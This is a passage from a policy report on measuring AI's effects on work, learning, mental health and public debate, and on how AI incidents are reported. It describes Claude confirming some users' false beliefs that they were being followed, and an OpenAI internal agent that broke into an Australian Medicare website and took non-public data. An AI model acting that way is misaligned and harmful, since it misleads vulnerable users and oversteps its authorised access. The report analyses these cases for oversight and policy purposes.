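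This doesn't necessarily mean that people use ChatGPT less for work. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* explains that Signals leaves out business accounts and so probably understates work use. If an employer buys ChatGPT for its staff, their work messages are no longer counted in the consumer figures. Later releases, including OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), also cover individual plans and describe people using ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* has publicly downloadable data up to June 2026.

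### Looking for harm in 1.5 million conversations

Most of these studies measure what people use AI for. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that could do harm. It examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", which a conversation has if it could leave the user with false beliefs, or if the user hands over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI.

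A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, users believed they were being followed, and Claude told them that ordinary events confirmed it. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

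The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A company with fewer programmers among its customers could therefore report a much higher overall rate even if its model behaved the same way.

Some users had already come to harm. Signs that the user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values appeared in 0.018%. Some had sent a message Claude wrote for them and came back to say they regretted it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because many people would never return to tell the chatbot what happened.

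The severe rates are less certain than the sample size suggests. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's. But there are only four levels, so a moderate case graded as severe would still count as agreement. The screening also missed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

To look for a trend, the team graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially from about June 2025. This might reflect a change in the models, in their users, or in who leaves ratings. For example, if models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will complain about mistakes, and emotional conversations will make up more of the sample.

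Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. A company that treated customer satisfaction as a sign of safety could therefore miss these problems, or even reward them.

### Turning a small rate into a number of people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the number at about 1.2 million people a week.

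A weekly figure can't be turned into a yearly one without knowing how many people are counted in more than one week. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people had such conversations every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week. The true number must lie between these, and OpenAI could narrow it down by counting each account once over a year.

The figure also doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Many of these people would have had suicidal thoughts without it, and it may have helped some of them. Estimating the danger would require knowing how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced the rate of unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65%, but didn't say what the rate had been.

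### Why most alarms can be false

Companies use automatic classifiers to find these conversations, and even a good classifier can greatly exaggerate a rare problem. The error rates in the following example are illustrative and don't describe OpenAI's system. Suppose that 0.15% of users really do show signs of suicidal planning. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among one million users, the results would be:

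| | Signs of suicidal planning | No such signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, or about 12%, are correct. If the company reported the share of users it had flagged, its rate would be 1.13%, more than seven times the true one. With 800 million users, its estimate would be about nine million people instead of 1.2 million.

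The false alarms also make changes in the true rate hard to detect. If the true rate doubled to 0.3%, the reported rate would rise by only about 12%. If the true rate stayed the same but a classifier update cut false alarms from 1% to 0.8%, the reported rate would fall by about 18%. A minister might then credit the company with an improvement even though its users' behaviour had not changed.

Analysts who know the classifier's error rates can correct for them:

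true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (1.1335% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.15%. But a small mistake in the false-alarm rate makes a large difference. An analyst who thought the rate was 0.9% instead of 1% would estimate 0.26%, which adds almost 900,000 people to the estimate among 800 million users.

A second check can help more. If another classifier with the same error rates reviewed the flagged users, about 92% of those it also flagged would be real cases. This assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since the same dark joke might fool both. Clinicians could also read a sample of conversations to measure the errors. Missed cases would be the hardest to find, because there would be only about one in every 6,600 unflagged users.

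OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, but its announcement gives no error rates for its system, so readers can't tell how far to trust the 0.15%. The accuracy a classifier needs also depends on its use. Showing a crisis-line number to nine people who don't need it does little harm, but sending the police to their homes would do much more.

### What company records leave out

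Even a perfect classifier can only examine conversations that a company stores and is willing to analyse. People can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers without sending the developer any record. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one copy might serve a whole hospital and another might never be run. Some people who run these models will have removed the safeguards, so some of the riskiest use may be missing from the data.

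An AI company's records leave out time spent on rival services and what people do after a chat ends. They also contain nothing about people who don't use AI, whom researchers need for comparison when they study whether AI has changed jobs or health.

Anthropic has also surveyed Claude users and linked their answers to their usage. The June index includes about 9,700 of these users, but only 12% were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. The survey may describe frequent Claude users fairly well, but it can't represent a country's population.

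### Three ways to fill the gaps

Governments could require every large provider to report the same basic figures. OpenAI reports the share of *weekly users* who show signs of a problem, while Sharma and colleagues report a share of *conversations*, so nobody can compare the two directly. A standard form could include both, along with users' age groups, the purposes of use, the safeguards in place and the classifier's error rates. It might start from the five aspects of use that Anthropic (2026) already tracks, which include how much autonomy people give Claude and whether they use it for work, study or personal matters. Since each company would probably use its own model to label conversations, a regulator should also have them all label the same test set. Standard reports would make trends easier to follow, but they would still leave out most open-weight use.

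A national statistics office could reach those users, and non-users too, by asking a random sample of the population which systems they use and what they did after a conversation. Such a survey would be much less useful for counting rare problems, such as acute crises, than for measuring how many people rely on chatbots for medical advice. If 5,000 people in the sample used chatbots every week and 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning, the sample would contain only seven or eight such people.

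The third option is to give independent researchers a legal right to company data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act does this for online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large" because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and need it to study systemic risks in the EU. The regulator requests the data from the company, which can object that access would endanger security or trade secrets but must propose an alternative. Lawmakers wrote these rules with social media and search in mind, so a chatbot falls under them only if it belongs to a designated service.

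A similar right for AI would change who makes the decisions. Anthropic chose its three partners itself, from groups it already knew and trusted, and could end the programme at any time. It found the pilot slow and expensive, even with three groups. A regulator that received hundreds of applications would need to set priorities, and someone would have to pay for the work.

Privacy is a stronger objection here than with social media, where much of the material is already public. Someone who tells a chatbot about an abusive partner could be in danger if the conversation leaked. Researchers can answer many questions with totals alone. OpenAI protects its published figures with techniques including differential privacy, which adds random noise so that one person's data barely affects the result. But totals can't show whether a classifier labelled a conversation correctly. A few approved researchers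 would have to read some conversations to check that, preferably in a secure facility and with the users' consent.

Trade secrets are easier to deal with. A competitor could profit from knowing which industries are adopting a product fastest, so a regulator might keep those figures confidential or publish them after a delay. A competitor would probably gain less from learning a classifier's error rate. A high rate of crisis conversations might still embarrass a company, especially if its rivals don't look for them. That is a good reason to require the same figures from all companies at once.

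## Measuring effects on work, health, learning and public debate

Company records can show that millions of people ask a chatbot for medical or career advice, but not whether those people end up healthier or better paid. For that, analysts need data on outcomes such as employment, exam results and symptoms of depression, all of which have many causes besides AI. For example, US payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs in November 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and AI is only one possible reason. To measure AI's effect, analysts have to compare what happened with what would have happened without AI, which they can estimate but not observe.

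### Three ways to estimate the effect

In a randomised trial, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except access to AI. This works only if the groups are large, most people stay in the study and the groups don't affect each other. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found that an AI tutor substantially improved British pupils' science scores, but treats the result as provisional, partly because so many pupils dropped out. If pupils who found the tutor useless were the most likely to drop out, the results would make it look better than it was.

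Labour economists cannot randomly assign AI to half of the economy, so they usually compare occupations that AI could affect a lot with occupations it could affect less. They measure how employment changed in each group and subtract one change from the other, a method known as *difference-in-differences*. The method assumes that without AI, employment in the two groups would have changed at the same rate.

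A before-and-after series needs only one group. An analyst might extend the trend in unemployment from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and attribute any departure from it to AI. This assumes that the old trend would have continued without AI, which is doubtful over several years. Recessions are a particular problem because they may cause job losses in the same months as AI does. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns.

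Estimates of AI's effect depend heavily on these assumptions. In a hypothetical example, employment falls by 8% in occupations exposed to AI and by 3% in others. The five-point gap equals AI's effect only if employment in the exposed occupations would also have fallen by 3% without AI. AI accounts for two points if high interest rates would have cut employment in those occupations by 6% anyway, and nine points if employment there would have grown by 1%.

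Analysts can check whether the groups' outcomes moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable but not proven, since something else may have affected one group at the same time as AI.

People can also move between the groups. Suppose each group starts with a million workers and would have lost 50,000 without AI. AI eliminates another 30,000 exposed jobs, but 20,000 of the people affected find work in the other occupations. As before, exposed employment falls by 8% and other employment by 3%. The gap of 5 percentage points overstates AI's effect, because AI removed only 3% of the exposed jobs and left total employment only 10,000 lower than it would have been.

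### Has AI reduced hiring of young workers?

The best-known comparison of this kind uses records from ADP, a company that handles payroll for many US employers. The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026, at firms that appear in the data for the whole period. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do and divides them into fifths.

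Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. By the same calculation, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

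The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Young people in exposed jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them than young people elsewhere. Employment fell most where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and it held steady or grew where they mainly use it to assist their own work. An explanation based on interest rates wouldn't predict that pattern. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changes the result, nor does leaving out technology companies change it much.

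Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless call their findings descriptive, not causal, and give several reasons for caution. Employment in more and less exposed occupations was already following different trends before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom. The remaining 17 are harder to attribute to the boom's end, because the decline continued for more than three years after those gains had disappeared.

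Adjusting for education changes the result more, because exposed jobs tend to employ graduates. It halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 points to 9. The smaller figure is fairer if young graduates are struggling because the pandemic disrupted their education and left them less prepared. But if they are struggling because AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

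The gap is also much smaller in a large US Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 points in the survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and about 13 points in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but not on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. The payroll sample also contains few very small firms and no new ones, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at companies it doesn't cover.

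The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has reached more reassuring conclusions. It studied the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation, which should shift quickly if AI is eliminating jobs on a large scale. Brookings' account of the first analysis describes a labour market that was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the acceleration began before AI was widely used, according to findings reproduced in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). Measures of exposure to AI showed no relationship with employment or unemployment. Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It* reports that an update with data to March 2026 still found no statistically significant fall in employment in the most exposed sectors.

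These results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. A 19% shortfall among these exposed young workers is therefore roughly 1% of all jobs. An analysis of the whole workforce could easily miss a change that small, and the monthly household survey behind many US labour statistics includes too few young people in each occupation to give a clear answer.

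Goldman Sachs takes a position between the two. In August, it reported that hiring problems were "clearly visible" in the data but limited to a few industries and groups of workers, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. By late October, the bank said the effects had spread beyond technology to industries such as finance and telecommunications.

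Older workers may be harmed too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over are hurt most. This is compatible with the payroll study, because a 23-year-old may never get a first job while a 45-year-old who loses one struggles to find another. A country that tracks only employment rates by age would miss much of the second problem.

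### When employers say AI caused a layoff

Goldman Sachs also counts layoffs that companies attribute to AI, with a total of 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. As Lichtenberg explains, a layoff counts only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason. The total leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink because companies don't replace people who leave. If the payroll study is right that the main effect is on hiring, the count misses most of that effect.

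The monthly figures are also erratic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, found that employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. AI's real effect on jobs is unlikely to have fallen by 97% in five months. A few large announcements can dominate a month, and the reasons companies find convenient to give can change.

A company that hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient. Critics call this "AI washing". US technology firms cited AI for nearly half of the 81,747 layoffs they announced in the first quarter of 2026, according to Particle.news, which also reports that analysts suspect companies of using automation as a catch-all excuse. A company that fears a backlash from staff or politicians has an incentive to play down AI's role instead. Amazon cut more than 30,000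 jobs in a few months during a push into AI, but blamed bureaucracy, according to the news digest Briefly.

Even an honest manager may not know whether AI caused a layoff. If a company cuts its marketing team to pay for data centres, AI caused the job losses in one sense, although no software has taken over the team's work. AI also creates jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend. Subtracting the layoffs from that figure would make little sense, because the layoff figure counts announcements while the construction figure is an estimate, and because the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished. Using a model of the net effect in industries that AI affects, Goldman estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in June.

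Some lawmakers want employers to report officially whether AI contributed to layoffs. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that file notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if automation, including AI, contributed to it. In the following months, the press reported that companies had filed hundreds of notices and that none had ticked the box. A US Senate bill from November 2025, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would go further by requiring major companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had left unfilled.

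Including unfilled posts would close the largest gap in Goldman's count, but employers would still be judging the cause themselves. A better form would ask for facts that an employer can look up, such as the number of staff and new hires in each occupation and age group, and which tasks the company has given to AI. Analysts could then compare companies that use AI heavily with those that don't. They would still have to account for which companies choose to adopt it. If fast-growing firms adopt AI first, for example, it will appear to create jobs.

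Governments also need to keep their survey questions consistent. The US Census Bureau found that 25% of business establishments were using AI in late 2026, but it had widened its question a year earlier to cover use in any part of the business. The new figures aren't directly comparable with the old ones, which leaves a gap in the record of how quickly AI spread.

### Why AI tutors helped some students and not others

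Researchers can run randomised trials much more easily in schools than in labour markets. Three trials published in 2026 gave students AI tutors and found very different effects. The effects are measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. A gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation moves a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60% of classmates.

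In Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covered 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classrooms used Google's Gemini in about half their lessons. They introduced a topic, had pairs of students work on it with Gemini, and then led a discussion. An independent organisation tested the students before and after. Those in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others (plausible range 0.03 to 0.49). Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. The other classrooms had ordinary lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of working in pairs on a tablet or computer with a carefully planned lesson.

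*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on a two-year trial in Tennessee in which struggling students at 18 middle schools used Khan Academy, an online learning service, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Their mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than those of students in the usual remedial classes. Earlier research found similar gains from Khan Academy without AI. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were short answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

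The University of Maryland tested an AI tutor built into its online course pages. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) covers 2,379 students and 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course, those with the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and course-site activity 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the tutor, but the evidence for this difference was weaker.

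*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that only 15% of the students used the tutor, which makes the result puzzling. If 15% of those with access used it and nobody else was affected, each user's grade would have to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student almost to the bottom of the class. More likely, the tutor's arrival changed how instructors taught or how whole classes studied, or chance differences among only 30 instructors produced some of the gap.

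A larger trial published in November, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, which had about 7,200 students in total, and randomly assigned each class to get its tool immediately or a term later. They also compared each class with earlier years of the same course, which helps to correct for differences that remain when only a few classes are randomised. Scores in supervised exams rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59.

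| Trial | How students used AI | Comparison | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | In pairs, in lessons led by teachers | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | By asking for help during remedial practice | Usual remedial classes, some with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Maryland | Rarely, through the course site | Sections without the tutor | −0.37 |
| 19 universities | Through tools their own instructors designed | Classes that received the tools later | +0.32 |

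Li and colleagues credit their result to instructors, who know their students and could keep improving the tools. The Sierra Leone trial supports this, since teachers there planned every AI lesson. In Tennessee, students had to ask for help themselves, and most didn't. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials with younger children in which nearly half of the pupils who worked alone never opened an AI reading tutor, even though their schools had set aside time for it.

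The choice of test matters too, because course grades can include homework done with AI, while a supervised exam shows what students can do alone. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) measured homework and exam scores in a course on mathematical proofs. Students with early access to AI scored 2.6 points higher on homework, but no better, and possibly slightly worse, on an exam without AI. Li and colleagues left out ten classes because students could have used AI in their exams. This was sensible, but they hadn't planned it, and decisions made after a trial has started can affect the result.

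Researchers can also choose whom to include in the average. The main Tennessee figure covers everyone the trial assigned to the programme, including students who left remedial classes because they had improved. For a full year of active participation, the estimate rises to 0.14. Khan Academy's founder explains why he prefers this figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. A teacher who can ensure that students take part may find it useful. A ministry deciding whether to buy the software for every school should use the lower figure, because some students will always leave or lose interest.

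*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that AI improved learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 earlier experiments. That is encouraging, but the average combines tools and settings as different as those in the table. For societal safety, the more important question is whether people trained with AI can still do critical work when it is unavailable. A country could track this by regularly testing samples of students, nurses and engineers without AI. These tests would reveal a decline in skills before an outage did, though they would not identify its cause.

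### Trials of chatbots and mental health

Company estimates of how many users show signs of crisis don't measure whether chatbots help or harm people. A trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College designed for treatment, gives some evidence of benefit. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list.

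Among participants with depression, symptom scores fell by about 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group. People often seek help when they feel worst and then improve anyway, so Therabot's effect was closer to 3.5 points than to the 6.1 a before-and-after comparison would have shown. Even 3.5 points may be too high, because people on a waiting list know they are not receiving treatment. Staff also monitored Therabot's messages for safety, which doesn't happen when someone confides in an ordinary chatbot.

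In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and randomly varied whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. At the end, those who had used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much time to spend using it, so loneliness may have caused heavy use instead of the other way round. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

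Neither trial was large or long enough to detect effects on rare outcomes such as suicide. National death records cover everyone, but they take months or years to arrive and don't show whether the person used a chatbot. Researchers could learn more from sudden changes in access. In November 2025, Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with them. A health service could compare emergency visits by 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds before and after the change. But if the 17-year-olds switched to another chatbot, the comparison would show little effect even if chatbots were harmful.

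### Why changed beliefs are harder to count than fake videos

A social media company can count the views of a fake video of a politician. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London identified 16 AI-made fakes or pieces of disinformation that went viral during Britain's 2024 general election, and 11 during that year's European and French elections. They found no evidence that these had changed the results. Such counts leave out private messages and fakes that nobody recognised, and they may be a poor guide to elections today, since convincing video has become much cheaper to make.

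Counts of election deepfakes can also include material that was not meant to deceive. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found no deceptive intent in half of the cases. For instance, some candidates had used AI openly in their own campaigns. In many of the deceptive cases, someone could have made a similar fake cheaply without AI.

View counts are an even weaker measure of beliefs. Imagine a survey in which 40% of people who saw a fake video distrust the politician in it, compared with 25% of those who didn't see it. The 15-point gap overstates the video's effect because people who already disliked the politician were more likely to watch and share it. Before the video appeared, 38% of the viewers already distrusted the politician, so if nothing else changed their minds, the video raised distrust among them by two points. Researchers could not have found this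 with a survey that began after the video spread.

Experiments like the persuasion trial avoid that problem because researchers decide what each participant sees. But researchers cannot rerun an election without AI to see whether the winner changes.

Trust is even harder to measure, because it can fall among people who have never seen a fake. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) tested this with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Randomly chosen readers saw how difficult it is to tell real photographs from AI-made ones. Their trust in news fell, including in that newspaper. Yet they visited its website 2.5% more often in the following days, and five months later they were slightly more likely to still subscribe.

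An indicator based on surveys would have recorded damage here, while one based on readership would have recorded an improvement. Both would be accurate, since people may trust news less in general and still value a source they consider more reliable than the alternatives. But these were existing readers of an established newspaper, and people without such a source may stop following the news. A government that wants to know whether AI is harming public debate should therefore measure trust, news habits and factual knowledge in the same people over several years, and include people who rarely read the news.

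### Comparing the indicators

The table rates how well each indicator can show that AI caused a change. Delays are approximate. The first row includes the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which regularly updates the payroll data.

| Indicator | Source | Delay | Strength of attribution | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment by age and occupation | Payroll companies | 1–2 months | Moderate, if exposed and less exposed jobs had similar trends before AI | New and very small firms |
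| Occupational mix | National household surveys | 1–3 months | Weak | Changes in small groups, such as young graduates |
| Layoffs blamed on AI | Company announcements | Days to weeks | Weak, since employers judge the cause | Hiring freezes and unfilled posts |
| Business use of AI | National business surveys | Weeks | None alone, since it measures exposure | How much work AI does |
| Scores in supervised exams | Randomised trials in schools and universities | 6 months to 3 years | Strong for the tool and setting tested | Newer tools and lasting effects |
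| Symptoms of depression or anxiety | Randomised trials | 1–2 years | Strong for the people and chatbot tested | Rare harms and unsupervised use |
| Suicides and emergency visits | Death and hospital records | Months to 2 years | Weak, unless access to AI changes suddenly | Whether the person used a chatbot |
| Views of AI-made political content | Social media companies and fact-checkers | Days to weeks | None for beliefs or votes | Private messages and undetected fakes |
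| Trust in news and institutions | Repeated surveys of the same people | Months to a year | Weak, unless combined with an experiment | Whether people act on their distrust |

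## Reporting and investigating incidents

An incident report describes what an AI system did in a particular case, whom it harmed and how its operator responded. Statistics on jobs, exam results and hospital visits rarely show what went wrong in a single case. A regulator that receives a report quickly can warn other users of the same system before the fault harms them too.

For incident reporting to work, someone has to detect the event, classify it as reportable and send the report to the right place. The recipient then has to triage it, or judge how urgent it is. After that, the event has to be investigated, the findings published and anything that turns out to be wrong corrected. A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how long the early stages can take.

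### The Medicare breach

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament in November, to reconstruct what happened next.

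| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website has a vulnerability | 88 |
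| 19 September | The prime minister's office, national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach, which it found only when it reviewed the records of billions of past agent runs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, called it the latest incident that the company hadn't known about for months. Documents released since then suggest that OpenAI knew in less than two months and took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia.

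The Australian government had the report for the last nine days. OpenAI had emailed it to an address for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. Services Australia then needed time to check it, since an agency can't alert the prime minister to every tip. But this one came from a large AI developer describing a break-in by its own system, and a simple triage rule could have sent such a message straight to a duty officer.

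Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public the following week. He said that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that investigators did not believe, at that stage, that the agent had accessed personal information. The delay was still dangerous because anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it before Services Australia knew about it.

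Government agencies can be slow to report too. Australian auditors found that Services Australia had taken 50 days or more to disclose 117 of its 165 reportable data breaches to the privacy regulator, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

### Incident, near miss or hazard?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to get governments to classify AI incidents in the same way. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out its definitions. An *AI incident* is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to a violation of legally protected rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, or harm to people's health, property, communities or the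 environment. An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The OECD has no separate term for a *near miss*, an event that would have caused harm if chance or a safeguard had not prevented it. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to suggest doses of medicine:

| Event | Usual term | OECD term |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot suggests ten times the right dose, and the patient falls ill | Incident | AI incident |
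| A pharmacist notices the wrong dose before the patient takes it | Near miss | AI hazard |
| A tester finds that the chatbot can make this mistake | Hazard | AI hazard |

The pharmacist's report is more useful than the tester's in showing that the mistake occurs in ordinary work and that only one person could have stopped it from reaching the patient. A database that gives both events the same label hides this difference. Perset and colleagues' severity scale classifies events as hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident or disaster, so it doesn't separate them either.

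The Medicare breach is hard to place on this scale. It was more than a theoretical danger, but if the agent saw no personal information and damaged nothing, one official might record it as a hazard. Another might treat the intrusion itself as harm to property.

The OECD compared four existing systems for describing AI, AI incidents and faulty products, and reduced their 88 criteria to a form with 29 fields. Seven are mandatory:

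- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system contributed to it, for example as a direct cause or because people relied on it too much;
- who is submitting the report, and their connection to the incident;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- the type of harm.

Optional fields cover the date, country, system, developer, industry, people affected, number of deaths or injuries, and any link to critical infrastructure. Others cover how widely the system is used, how much it can do without human approval, and what the organisation has done in response.

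A short form encourages people to report, and a patient may not know which model a hospital uses. But without a date, country or system name, an analyst may not be able to tell whether two reports describe the same event. Perset and colleagues suggest that authorities can make more fields mandatory. A government might do that for companies and keep the short form for everyone else. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, recommend a similar mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, all built from the same standard components.

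### What the law requires

Laws for the most advanced models define incidents more narrowly than the OECD does. The table compares the main duties to report incidents. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Harm from a catastrophic risk; injury or death after someone steals or alters a model's weights, or after loss of control; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Much the same events as in California | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
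| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" in the Act. In the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other harm |
| Recipient | California Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
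| What becomes public | Anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 | Yearly reports by the new office | No general duty to publish incident reports |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since January 2026 | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | Yes, since August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission since August 2026 |

The EU column covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The code's deadlines apply to companies that have signed it, and other developers have to meet the Act's requirement in their own way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53. The paper lists the triage of incident information among the choices California has to make as it puts its law into practice.

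The Medicare breach was serious enough to reach a prime minister, but it probably doesn't meet any of the triggers in California's law on frontier AI incidents. It injured nobody, caused far less than a billion dollars of damage and involved no known deception of OpenAI.

Even if these laws had covered the breach, their deadlines would have shortened only the middle part of the delay. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI's email would have been due 14 days earlier under California's 15-day deadline and 26 days earlier under New York's 72-hour deadline. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before that, because the deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident. A company that monitors its agents poorly could meet a short deadline and still report an incident months after it happened. Legislators who want earlier reports would also need to set standards for monitoring, including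 for agents that a company uses only internally.

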